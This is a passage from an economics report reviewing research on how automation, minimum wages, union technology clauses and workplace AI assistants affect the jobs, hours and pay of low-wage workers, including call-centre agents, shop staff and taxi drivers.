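The $825 comes from the simplest comparison. When the economists compared workers of the same company in the same quarter and allowed for regional trends, wages fell by 1.1%, or about $315 a year. When they compared shop workers with hourly workers outside retail in the same county, shop workers' income fell by 4.4%, though this may overstate the loss if the warehouse raised the other workers' pay. All the estimates are negative, but the largest is four times the smallest.

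Hourly rates hardly moved, but employers cut hours. The 1.1% estimate amounts to about 20 minutes off the average hourly worker's 31-hour week. A shop can cut hours without dismissing anyone, most easily for part-timers, who lost 2.5% while full-time workers lost about 1%. The newest employees lost three times as much as the longest-serving, and workers over 64 lost 3.6%. Among people who were already using much of their credit limit, more fell behind on card payments.

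These figures cover only people who were in the data both before and after the opening, so they leave out workers who lost their jobs. Some workers did lose jobs, as shops in the same county cut their staff by 2.1%, and their chance of closing in a given year rose by 3 percentage points from a base of 13.6%. The payroll data would also leave out income from second jobs that workers took elsewhere to make up their hours, which would make their losses look larger than they were.

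Chava and colleagues also estimate that a county with a new warehouse lost 938 retail jobs per quarter and gained 256 in transport and warehousing and 143 in restaurants. The direction is plausible, but losing that many retail jobs every quarter would remove more than a tenth of the county's total in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller changes at individual shops.

Amazon's 2025 report on its economic impact, by contrast, cites research by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which found 12,000 fewer unemployed residents in a county five years after a large warehouse opened. Both accounts could be true, because a county can gain jobs while its shop workers lose hours. Chava and colleagues, however, found only weak evidence of lower unemployment. Whether a warehouse job is a good replacement for a shop job also depends on the pace of the work, which software often sets.

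### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Care work is a useful contrast because employers in an ageing country struggle to find enough staff. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied nursing homes in Japan, where some regions subsidised care robots more generously than others. They used those differences in subsidies to predict which homes would have robots for reasons unrelated to the homes' own staffing.

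Nursing homes that adopted robots employed more people and had less trouble keeping staff. All of the employment growth was among care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. The monthly pay of nurses with regular contracts fell, which the economists interpret as a sign of a lighter workload. But monthly pay would also fall if nurses earned less per hour, so the drop alone doesn't show that they worked less. The method also assumes that regions with generous subsidies did not differ in other ways that affected staffing, such as how scarce care workers were.

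*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a later paper by the same three economists, follows homes over time. It again links robots with more staff and better retention, most strongly for care workers on non-regular contracts and for robots that monitor residents. A sensor that alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed takes over some of the watching, but a person still has to come and help. Both papers measure outcomes by nursing home, so neither can show how a particular care worker's earnings changed.

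### The losses on one scale

Three of these studies allow a rough comparison of what a worker gains or loses in a year. The last column converts each percentage into dollars for a hypothetical salary of $30,000.

| Workers | Change in yearly earnings | On $30,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing staff of automating Dutch firms (Bessen and colleagues) | −1.8% (9% spread over five years) | −$540 |
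| Dutch workers whose tasks robots can do (Acemoglu and colleagues) | −1.5% | −$450 |
| Their colleagues in the same study | +1.5% | +$450 |
| US hourly shop workers near a new warehouse (Chava and colleagues) | −1.1% to −4.4% | −$330 to −$1,320 |

In Germany the average effect on exposed workers' earnings was close to zero. The Finnish and Japanese results don't fit the table because they mainly concern the number and mix of staff.

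These changes are small compared with those in national wage records, where groups of American workers that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks to automation ended up with pay about 20% lower relative to others. Both findings can be true because the American figure covers 36 years and many rounds of automation, and includes people who entered the labour market after the better jobs had gone. Linked records usually follow people who already had a job, for a few years after a single automation purchase, and average the few who were displaced with the many who were not.

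### Why the countries differ

Rules on dismissal explain some of the differences. A Dutch employer can dismiss someone only on a limited set of legal grounds, and Acemoglu and colleagues think this is partly why they found little effect on existing workers' employment. In Germany, plants' tendency to keep their workers was twice as strong in regions with above-average union membership, although Dauth and colleagues caution that such regions may differ in other ways. Rules like these protect people who have a job, but they do less for school-leavers looking for their first job and nothing for workers whose employer closes.

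The effect on jobs also depends on demand. Almost all of the offsetting job growth in Germany came from robots in the car industry, which exports much of its output and can therefore sell more when its costs fall. American regions lost about twice as many manufacturing jobs per robot as German ones, and their service jobs did not grow enough to make up for the loss. An American shop with a warehouse nearby loses customers and gains no new market to replace them.

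The rest of the variation comes from what researchers count as automation. A Finnish subsidy for new equipment, a German estimate of robots per county and a Dutch accounting entry for automation services measure different things. They would probably give different results even within one country, as the two Dutch studies did.

### The missing service workers

Nearly all the robots in these studies are in factories, which reflects the available data more than where firms spend their money. According to Bessen and colleagues, Dutch shops and wholesalers spent an average of €1,177 per worker each year on automation services, compared with €1,076 for manufacturers and €245 for hotels and restaurants.

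About 12,000 of the 35,567 firms in that study are in retail, wholesale, hotels or restaurants, which makes it the best evidence here on service employers that automate. The draft reports losses across sectors, but it cannot separate the pay of cashiers or kitchen staff from that of their managers. The American payroll data have the same gap because they don't list occupations. They also come mostly from large chains, so they provide little evidence on small shops, which were more likely to close. Both datasets leave out self-employed drivers, who have no employer to report their pay.

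## Minimum wages, unions and the threat to automate

Employers choose when to automate, often while they are growing, so researchers who use payroll records struggle to find a fair comparison. A minimum wage rise can provide a better one, because a legislature sets the date and the amount, and employers on one side of a state border must pay more while those on the other side don't. If the employers who must pay more then buy more machines, or employ fewer people in jobs that machines can do, the higher wage is the likely reason. Economists call this a natural experiment, an event that resembles a trial although nobody planned it as one.

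The method has two weaknesses. First, states tend to raise the minimum wage when their economies are doing well, and a strong economy also affects hiring and investment. Second, an employer that automates only because of a wage rise is buying a machine that wasn't worth buying at the old wage. These are often the so-so machines of the task model, and their effects may be a poor guide to those of technology that firms would buy at any wage.

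### Jobs that a machine could do

No official survey records how much all US employers spend on automation, so early studies counted jobs instead. *People Versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2017) used the monthly US household survey from 1980 to 2015 to study workers with no more than a high-school education. It classed a job as automatable if it was in the most routine third of those workers' jobs, using the same score that Autor and Dorn had applied to commuting zones.

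Lordan and Neumark found that a 10% higher minimum wage lowered the automatable share of low-skilled workers' jobs by about 1%, for example from 300 to about 297 in every 1,000. In manufacturing the fall was 1.8%. Workers in automatable jobs also became more likely to be out of work or in a worse job, and the oldest and youngest workers, women and Black workers were affected most. They note that most minimum wage research looks at teenagers, so it would miss effects on older workers such as a 55-year-old machine operator.

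The manufacturing result needs some caution. The effect is largest there, which is odd because most factory workers earn well above the minimum wage. States that often raised their minimum may also have been losing factory work for other reasons.

The Chicago Fed's *Does Automation Always Lead to a Decline in Low-Wage Jobs?* (2019) summarises Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan's research on the lowest-paid jobs from 1999 to 2009. It compares cashiers with food preparation workers, who often work in the same places for similar pay. After a 10% rise in the minimum wage, the number of cashiers fell by 2.3% on average, while the number of food preparation workers did not change noticeably. Cashiers spend far more of their time on routine mental tasks such as adding up a bill.

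Across all low-wage occupations, employment in jobs with a high share of routine mental work, such as hotel desk clerk, fell by 0.9% one year after a 10% rise in the minimum wage and by 1.3% after two years. But total low-wage employment did not fall, because employment in jobs that involve dealing with people grew. Aaronson and Phelan suggest three possible reasons. A shop with self-scanners needs staff to help customers, at least until they learn to use them. A café that replaces its till with an ordering app has more room behind the counter, so it can make more drinks, shorten the queue and hire more baristas. Shops and restaurants that rely heavily on labour may also close and lose their customers to more automated ones with a different mix of jobs.

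Workers who had been in routine jobs lost little. They were slightly less likely to be employed afterwards, and they missed part of the raise that other low-wage workers got. One reason they didn't lose more is the wage floor, since a cashier on the minimum who becomes a barista can't legally earn less. A machine operator who loses a union wage can take a much larger pay cut.

*The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (Aaronson and Phelan, 2020) repeated the analysis for 2010 to 2018, when 29 states (counting Washington, DC) raised their minimum wage and information technology became over 20% cheaper. Job losses had spread to routine manual work, and the total loss linked to routine tasks had doubled. Jobs dealing with people still grew, but perhaps no longer by enough to offset these losses.

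Gains and losses roughly cancelled out for White and Asian American workers, but other workers of colour, especially Black workers, had a net loss of jobs. Only a small part of that gap arose because these workers already held more routine jobs. Most of it came from larger losses and smaller gains in the same kinds of work, and this pattern was strongest in states where a measure of racial resentment had risen most. Aaronson and Phelan consider this consistent with discrimination.

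The economists in these studies did not observe whether employers installed machines. Aaronson and Phelan found that moving work abroad could not explain their results, as expected for cashiers. But a shop could also employ fewer cashiers after a wage rise without automating, because it closes earlier or lets queues grow.

### Spending on robots and software

Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, have direct evidence of robot purchases from customs records of imports, which they linked to confidential Census Bureau data on US manufacturers from 1992 to 2021. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8% relative to the average. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* that the data cover about 240,000 single-site firms, and that the estimate was 8.4%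 when the economists compared only firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border.

The 8% increase is relative to a small base. If 10 in every 1,000 firms would have bought robots anyway, a 10% rise in the minimum wage would bring the number to 10.8. The border comparison is the strongest part of the study because firms a few miles apart share much the same local economy. However, import records do not identify factories that buy their robots from American dealers.

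The study covers only manufacturing, where few people earn the minimum wage, and does not measure what happened to the workers. A robot that welds car parts is also a poor guide to the effects of a restaurant kiosk. Robert Seamans, one of the study's economists, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful" and recommends retraining for workers.

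Dai and Qiu (2024), in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, studied shops, hotels and restaurants, the employers that matter most to low-paid workers. For 13 state minimum-wage rises of at least 25 cents, they compared sites in border counties with sites just across the border, where the minimum had not changed. Data on technology budgets came from a marketing company that interviews IT managers.

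After a minimum wage rise, annual IT budgets grew by about half a percentage point of revenue, or 22%. Estimates of the increase range from $10,328 to $66,808 a year per site. Most of the increase was at sites whose parent companies had 50 to 499 employees. Employment was 2.7% lower than at the comparison sites, and the fall was largest in industries with the most routine jobs.

An IT budget is a loose measure of automation. One visible result was two more personal computers per site, and a back-office computer may not replace any workers. Studies of total investment also disagree. Dai and Qiu cite two studies in which American firms that depend on low-wage labour cut their investment after minimum-wage rises, and one in which manufacturers spent more on machinery. Both could happen at once if, for example, a restaurant chain buys tablets for its existing restaurants but opens fewer new ones.

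Higher labour costs may also influence what inventors work on. Research published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, links minimum-wage rises to applications for automation patents but finds no link to other patents.

### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California set a minimum wage of $20 an hour for fast-food chains with at least 60 restaurants nationwide, while the minimum for other employers stayed at $16. This 25% rise in one low-paid industry is much larger than most increases in the earlier studies, and economists have since published sharply different estimates of its effects.

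| Study | Pay | Jobs or staffing | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reich and Sosinskiy, University of California, Berkeley | +11% | no loss | about +1.5% |
| Dube | +7% | between −2% and +2% | not measured |
| *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* | not reported | −3.5% after two years | not measured |
| Clemens and colleagues | not reported | not measured | +3.3% to +3.6% |
| Pandit | not measured | −8% (staff on site) | not measured |

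The Berkeley figures come from Truthout, a news site, which reports that the raise increased restaurants' total costs by about 3% and that they passed half of the increase on to customers. The team's first report, in 2024, put the price rise at 3.7%, or about 15 cents on a $4 hamburger, according to KQED.

Much of the disagreement over jobs comes from the choice of comparison group. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) first used ordinary difference-in-differences and found that jobs fell by 0.19% for each 1% rise in pay, or about 1.3% in total. When Dube weighted the comparison group so that its earlier trend matched California's, the estimated loss shrank to about 0.3%. Across 32 versions of the calculation, estimates ranged from a 2% loss to a gain of nearly 2%.

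*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* uses the same two official datasets and finds that jobs were down 3% in one and 1.5% in the other after one year, and about 3.5% in both after two. Because the choice of comparison matters so much, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026) built over a thousand comparisons in *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls*.

Economists also disagree about the effects of minimum wages outside California. Dube calculates that the typical state minimum-wage increase since 2010 eliminated almost no jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reply that such results depend on which increases and places economists include. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* interprets their estimates as an average loss of about 1% of jobs.

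A count of jobs can also miss a cut in hours. Pandit (2025), in *Simply Can't Wait*, used phone-location data to count visits of more than four hours to fast-food restaurants, on the assumption that most people who stay that long work there. These visits fell by 8% relative to full-service restaurants and shops. The fall could reflect fewer staff, fewer shifts, or managers splitting long shifts into short ones. Northeastern Global News' *What happened after the fast-food pay raise in California?* reports that the contraction began after the law passed in September 2023, some months before employers had to pay $20.

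Dube's clearest result is a fall in the rate at which staff quit or were dismissed, which the estimates imply was 12% to 29%. This fits the idea that fast-food employers have monopsony power, so that a higher wage keeps people who would otherwise leave and the employer saves on hiring and training.

None of these statistical studies counted kiosks. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) that machines played little part, because higher prices alone can explain the lost jobs. Customers buy about 0.8% less restaurant food when its price rises by 1%. Given the estimated price rises, that implies a fall of about 4% in fast-food sales, close to the 3.2% fall in jobs that Tabarrok takes as the best estimate. On this reading, customers paid for most of the raise, and many of them have low incomes.

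The match is less convincing if the Berkeley team is right that prices rose by only 1.5%. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who produced the higher estimate, say in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* that changes in how restaurants operate and in the quality of the food probably explain part of the price rise, so automation could have played some part. Comparisons with other states would also miss kiosks that chains install nationwide. Dai and Qiu note that Wendy's began rolling out kiosks in 2017, after its labour costs rose in 2016.

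The main evidence for faster automation comes from restaurant owners. Researchers from the University of California, Santa Cruz, visited more than 100 outlets and, according to CalMatters (2026), reported fewer hours, the end of overtime, and more order kiosks, mobile apps and AI systems that take drive-through orders. Michael Reich, one of the Berkeley economists, told Stocktonia (2026) that the researchers had not checked these accounts against interviews with workers. Owners who opposed the law have a reason to blame it for kiosks they might have bought anyway, although they also know better than anyone why they bought them.

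### A threat can lower pay without a machine

The task model already allows for a worker accepting lower pay to keep the employer from buying a machine. The size of the pay cut depends on what each side could do if they failed to agree. The worker could take another job, and the employer could leave the position empty or, if the technology exists, automate it.

Suppose a worker produces $24 an hour and could earn $15 elsewhere. If the employer's only alternative is an empty position that earns nothing, the two together gain $9 an hour by agreeing. If they split the gain equally, the worker earns $19.50. Now a machine becomes available that does the same work for $18 an hour. The employer could make $6 an hour without the worker, so the joint gain from agreeing is only $3, and the worker's pay falls to $16.50. The employer keeps the worker, who is cheaper than the machine, and makes $3 an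 hour more than before.

| | Worker produces $24 an hour | Worker produces $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No machine available | $19.50 | $22.50 |
| Machine available for $18 | $16.50 | $16.50 |

In the second row, the worker gets nothing from becoming more productive, because the machine's cost now limits the wage.

Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built the threat to automate into a model of the whole economy in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024). In their model, a firm that can't fill a vacancy may automate the position instead. Automation is most attractive in a boom, when output is worth more, so the threat is strongest when workers would normally win raises. They fitted the model to US data and concluded that the threat helps explain why wages move so little over the business cycle while unemployment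 moves so much. They inferred the threat from the model's fit to national figures, without data on actual negotiations.

There is little direct evidence on whether the threat to automate lowers wages. The closest is the Dutch finding that when competitors adopted robots, workers whose tasks robots could do lost income relative to their colleagues, even at firms without robots. The threat of automation could explain this, but so could firms losing orders to those competitors.

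Threats to close or move a workplace are better documented than threats to automate. *No Holds Barred* (2009), by Kate Bronfenbrenner of Cornell University, examined about 1,000 US votes on whether to form a union and reported that employers had threatened to close the site in 57% of them. In an earlier study, unions won 38% of votes where employers made such threats and 51% where they did not. Employers may threaten more where they expect a close vote, so the threats may not explain the whole gap. A threat to install machines might be more believable than a threat to move, because some employers, such as Las Vegas hotels, can't relocate but can buy check-in kiosks.

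The threat to automate should matter most to workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, including many clerks and machine operators. An employer can't use it to push a cashier's pay below the legal minimum, but can use it to oppose a campaign to raise that minimum. The prospect of kiosks featured heavily in the argument over California's law.

### What unions have won

Some unions bargain over technology. The Culinary Workers Union represents about 60,000 hotel and casino workers in Nevada, including housekeepers, cooks and cocktail servers. Its 2018 contracts in Las Vegas included terms on new technology. The union extended those terms in November 2023, when it settled with MGM Resorts, Caesars and Wynn shortly before a strike deadline.

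Under these contracts, hotels can still buy new technology, but they must give the union up to six months' notice if it could affect jobs, and they must train workers for the jobs it creates. A worker who loses a job to technology, including AI, receives $2,000 for each year of service and can seek another position in the company. The union also won the right to bargain over systems that track workers' locations.

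Advance notice of automation gives the union time to negotiate while the employer can still change its plans. Severance pay raises the cost of replacing a worker, which weakens the employer's threat to automate. In the bargaining example, if severance added $2 an hour to the effective cost of the $18 machine, the worker's pay would rise from $16.50 to $17.50, even if the hotel never paid any severance.

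Few low-paid service workers have such protection. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and far fewer do in restaurants. California has also created a council of employers' and workers' representatives that can raise the fast-food wage further. The council deals with pay and working conditions across the industry, while the Culinary Union can negotiate over individual kiosks in a single hotel.

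### Whether the clauses slow productivity

Opponents of such clauses argue that if replacing a worker costs more, employers will keep people doing work that machines could do more cheaply, and customers will pay for it. They also expect hotels without a union to automate first and take business from those with one, so the union's members may lose their jobs anyway. Barry Hirsch, an American labour economist, provides some support for the concern about investment. He found that unionised companies invest less in equipment and research than similar non-union ones. But his research covers unions in general, whose members can claim part of the return on any investment, and does not isolate the effect of technology clauses.

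The reply is that some of the machines these clauses block would have lowered output, as in the earlier example of a worker who earns $20.25 an hour and could earn $15 elsewhere. Suppose this worker has ten years' service and so would receive $20,000 under the Culinary Union's terms.

| Machine's cost per hour | Employer's saving in a year | Time to recover the severance | Effect on the economy's output |
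|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $4,680 | 4.3 years | $3 an hour lower |
| $15 | $10,920 | 1.8 years | none |
| $12 | $17,160 | 1.2 years | $3 an hour higher |

The $18 machine would waste resources, and the payment is most likely to stop that purchase. It only slightly delays the purchase of the $12 machine. The payment would also cover almost two years of the worker's lost pay. But the result depends on how much more the worker earns than other jobs pay. If the worker earned only what other jobs paid, every machine the clause blocked would have raised output.

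Clauses that forbid machines are harder to defend, because they block good machines as well as bad ones. The contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated terminals. On the West Coast, the dockworkers' union agreed in 1960 to give up work rules that had kept cargo handling slow. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Ports mechanised quickly afterwards. Dockworkers could demand those terms because they could shut down a port, whereas a few hundred fast-food workers spread over a hundred restaurants do not have that kind of power.

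Severance terms also protect only current employees. A hotel can avoid paying severance by waiting for its front-desk clerks to retire and not hiring successors. In fast food, where many workers leave within a year, an employer under the Culinary Union's terms could replace most of its cashiers for $2,000 each or less.

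## Workplace trials of AI assistants

An AI assistant leaves the work with the person, unlike the replacement machines that severance clauses and threats to automate concern. An employer can give the assistant to some staff and not others, so economists can compare the two groups directly, which they can rarely do with robots or kiosks. Their studies measure speed and quality well, but almost none measure pay.

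### A chat assistant for support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. The customers were small businesses in the United States with payroll, tax or login problems, and a typical chat lasted 40 minutes. The company bought an assistant built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The software followed each chat and showed the agent, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to technical documents. The agent could send, edit or ignore the suggestions.

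Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Agents had to attend a three-hour training session before using the tool, and only two people ran the sessions, so members of the same team started in different months. The economists used these staggered starts to compare agents who had the tool with agents who did not yet have it or never got it, using a difference-in-differences method.

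| Measure | Before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes (9%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | no real change |

The tool shortened chats and helped agents handle several customers at once, so chats per hour rose by more than shorter chats alone would explain. Part of the gain may therefore come from agents being busier each hour.

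Managers decided who went to training first, and if they favoured their strongest agents, the tool would look more effective than it was. Agents who later got the tool had already been resolving more issues than those who never got it. When the economists compared each agent with their own past and allowed for growing experience, the estimated gain fell from 24% to 15%. A pilot in August 2020 had assigned about 50 workers at random and gave a similar result, but the economists had no records of its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with everyone else.

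### What newcomers learned

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour with the tool. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents in their first month also made large gains, while those with more than a year in the job made none. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 issues an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach the same rate.

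Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spread the habits of the best agents. Its supplier had trained it on past chats, with extra weight on those of top performers, who tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution. After the rollout, low-skilled and high-skilled agents worded their chats more alike, and the low-skilled agents changed more. The economists call this evidence suggestive, since wording also depends on what customers ask about.

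The assistant sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that some agents had learned from the tool. That matters for pay because workers can take their skills to another employer.

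The job also became more pleasant in some ways. Customers wrote more politely, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the attrition rate fell by about 10 percentage points from a base of 25%. The attrition finding is weaker than the others because each person leaves only once, so there is no earlier record for comparison, and because managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

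### Pay for the agents who trained the tool

About 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines. Some worked for the software company and others for outsourcing firms. Fortune (2026) puts call-centre pay in the Philippines at about $243 to $1,948 a month.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, whom the company hired or its total demand for staff. Managers told them that bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. The managers believed that some agents had earned bigger bonuses with the tool, but said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people reach them.

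Suppose agents earn $350 a month plus a $150 bonus if they reach the target. These figures are invented, but the bonus is within the range the managers gave.

| Stage | Target, issues per hour | New agent | Experienced agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 2.0 | resolves 1.8, earns $350 | resolves 2.2, earns $500 |
| With the tool | 2.0 | resolves 2.1, earns $500 | resolves 2.2, earns $500 |
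| After the target rises | 2.3 | resolves 2.1, earns $350 | resolves 2.2, earns $350 |

The new agent resolves 17% more issues for the same pay. The experienced agent gains nothing from the tool and loses $150 a month without slowing down. The tool may have been trained partly on that agent's chats.

Top agents' chats were valuable to the company as training material, but the bonuses managers described rewarded only the agents' own work with customers, and the economists mention no payment for the chats. They suggest companies may need to pay for them, because top agents increasingly followed the AI's suggestions too, and a tool that learns mostly from its own advice may get worse at new problems. One manager told them that some contact centres now have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. New tasks like this can raise demand for workers, though the economists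 don't say what this one pays.

### Taxi drivers in Yokohama

Pay depends more directly on productivity for drivers who work on commission. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied 520 taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, who could use an app called AI Navi for free in December 2019. The app predicted where customers were likely to be and suggested a route to them. Drivers chose when to switch it on and did so mostly when business was slow. As a result, searches for customers lasted 15.6 minutes on average with the app and 11.7 without it.

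The economists therefore compared searches by the same driver, after allowing for the district and the exact date and hour. As a check, they also used the fact that drivers switched on the app sooner when a passenger had taken them to an unfamiliar district. They estimated with both methods that the app cut search time by about 5%. The economists also ranked drivers by how fast they had found customers in the two months before the trial. Search time fell by about 7% for the least skilled third and 6% for the middle third, but hardly changed for the most skilled. The gap between the top and bottom thirds narrowed by about 14%.

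The study has no data on earnings, but its other figures can be used for a rough estimate. Drivers spent 58% of their working time looking for customers, so a 7% shorter search would let a driver fit in about 4% more trips per hour. The app did not noticeably change the fare per trip, and drivers keep a fixed share of their fares, usually 45% to 60%, so their commission would also rise by about 4%. However, drivers have a guaranteed minimum salary, and if a driver's commission was below it, the taxi company would keep the extra fares until the commission exceeded the minimum.

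The app saved about a minute per search, but few drivers benefited, because they used it in only 5% of searches and 61% never tried it. The economists suggest that the saving may be too small for drivers to notice.

### Later trials in call centres

The online retailer Alibaba ran a larger and stricter test in early 2024, giving an assistant to a random half of 5,940 chat agents who handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. All had less than a year in the job. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 8% faster but finished the whole chat only 1% faster. Their customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The assistant could word a reply but could not offer a refund that Alibaba's rules did not allow. The chats also lasted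 under eight minutes, much less than those at the American software company, so there was less time to save.

Ratings rose by 0.81 on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents with the lowest initial ratings, and fell by 0.28 for the fifth with the highest. The top group's customers were also slightly more likely to come back. Ni and colleagues think the tool led top agents to spend longer on other chats between replies. The estimated gain for the lowest-rated agents may be too high, because it is about as large as the entire rise in their ratings during the trial, and agents with unusually bad ratings in one month tend to do better in the next, with or without a tool.

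Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied about 150 call-centre agents at a European financial company. Trainers had previously reviewed three calls per agent before each coaching session. In 2023 the trainers of two of the five teams received AI software that analysed every call, including its topic, the agent's phrasing and the time the customer spent on hold. The agents never used the software themselves. Calls became about 9% shorter, 17% for newer agents and 7% for longer-serving ones. Only two teams were in the programme, so other changes in those teams could have affected the result.

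The average number of calls handled per day did not rise, because the agents only answered incoming calls, but they handled more on the busiest days. In a call centre like this, customers may wait less and agents may have more time between calls, or the employer may schedule fewer hours.

Software that takes over the easy part of a job has different effects from software that gives advice. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a telemarketing trial with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers, in which an AI chatbot filtered out people who weren't interested. Less skilled agents took longer to complete their work because the customers who reached them were more difficult. This fits the theory that automating a job's easy tasks raises the expertise it requires.

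### AI that answers the customer itself

In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI system that handled whole customer conversations. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 freelance workers, 302 of whom Alibaba randomly assigned to supervise the system while also answering other customers. Only about 6% of chats were simple enough for the AI at the time, but that share is likely to be higher now because language models have improved greatly.

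Chats that the system could handle took about 17% less time, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower out of five. Workers also had to finish most of the chats that the AI started:

| How the chat ended | Share of chats the AI started | Length compared with a human-only chat | Rating compared with a human-only chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | much shorter | −0.86 |
| Worker took over a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44% | about 20% longer | no clear difference |
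| Worker chose to step in early | 12% | about 10% longer | −0.52 |
| Worker took over after software detected an unhappy customer | 9% | at least 40% longer | −0.93 |

Workers made less effort with the unhappy customers. They sent about 9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other chats, and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. Pay may also have contributed, because Alibaba paid workers by the chat, so a long argument with an angry customer earned them no more than a quick answer.

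The pay rule also gave workers part of the gain. Chats on the AI's list counted towards the supervising worker's pay even when the AI resolved them alone. Alibaba apparently did not apply the quality bonus it used elsewhere to these chats. Wang and colleagues don't report what workers earned. Alibaba could cut the payment for these chats once the AI needs less supervision, much as the American managers described raising targets.

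The workers spent some of the time they saved on customers the AI could not help. Chats with those customers became about 2% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

### Why faster work may not mean higher pay

Narrowing the gap in output between workers narrows the gap in pay only if pay follows output. Pay may not follow output if employers raise targets, as in the bonus example, or need fewer workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work, though better service might bring in more requests.

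Making a job easier to enter can also hold down its pay, as in Autor and Thompson's account of inventory clerks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year and that each departure costs an American employer $10,000 to $20,000. An experienced agent has some bargaining power because a replacement takes months to become equally good. If a newcomer with the tool can reach that level in two months, the experienced agent has less bargaining power.

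The software improved the written English of agents in the Philippines more than that of agents in the United States. The median US customer service agent earns about $3,700 a month for full-time work, nearly twice the top of Fortune's range for the Philippines. A tool that makes the two groups more similar could raise demand for Filipino agents and weaken the position of American ones.

Pay can also rise for the workers an employer keeps. CX Network's *Organizations paying more to hire service agents despite AI-driven restructuring*, a trade press article, reports that some companies have cut staff and kept a small group of skilled agents for complex cases. In AlphaGalileo's *AI narrows the productivity gap*, Daiji Kawaguchi, an economist on the taxi study, expects employers to look for other abilities, such as communication skills, once software does the forecasting.

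### From one firm to a market

The two groups in a trial usually work for the same employer on the same pay scale, so comparing them misses any cut in pay or hiring that affects both. The comparison also misses competitors' losses, as do studies of single firms that buy robots. If every driver in Yokohama has the app and the number of passengers stays the same, most of the extra fares come from other drivers. Kanazawa and colleagues note this risk, and add that shorter waits might attract more passengers.

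Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either an AI voice system or a human recruiter. Recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, the jobs were in customer service, and those hired after an AI interview were also more likely to stay. But if the number of vacancies was fixed, some of those offers would otherwise have gone to applicants in the other group. The trial therefore shows that the interview method affects who gets a job, but it doesn't show that AI interviews create jobs.

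Trials inside companies also leave out people whom the company would not hire. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, point out that employers select their staff, so workers in the same firm and occupation tend to have similar schooling. A tool that helps a weak call-centre agent catch up with a strong one may do much less for someone who left school at 15. The trials come mostly from call centres, which already record every conversation and its outcome. Care aides, cooks and cleaners leave no such record, and much of their work is physical, which a text assistant can't do.

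National figures cover the whole market but have no comparison group. Call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, and the country's unemployment rate fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune that mass displacement by AI should have shown up first in the Philippines. But unemployment in 2021 was high because of the pandemic, and call-centre employment might have grown faster without AI. Some of the new jobs may also have replaced better-paid ones in American call centres.

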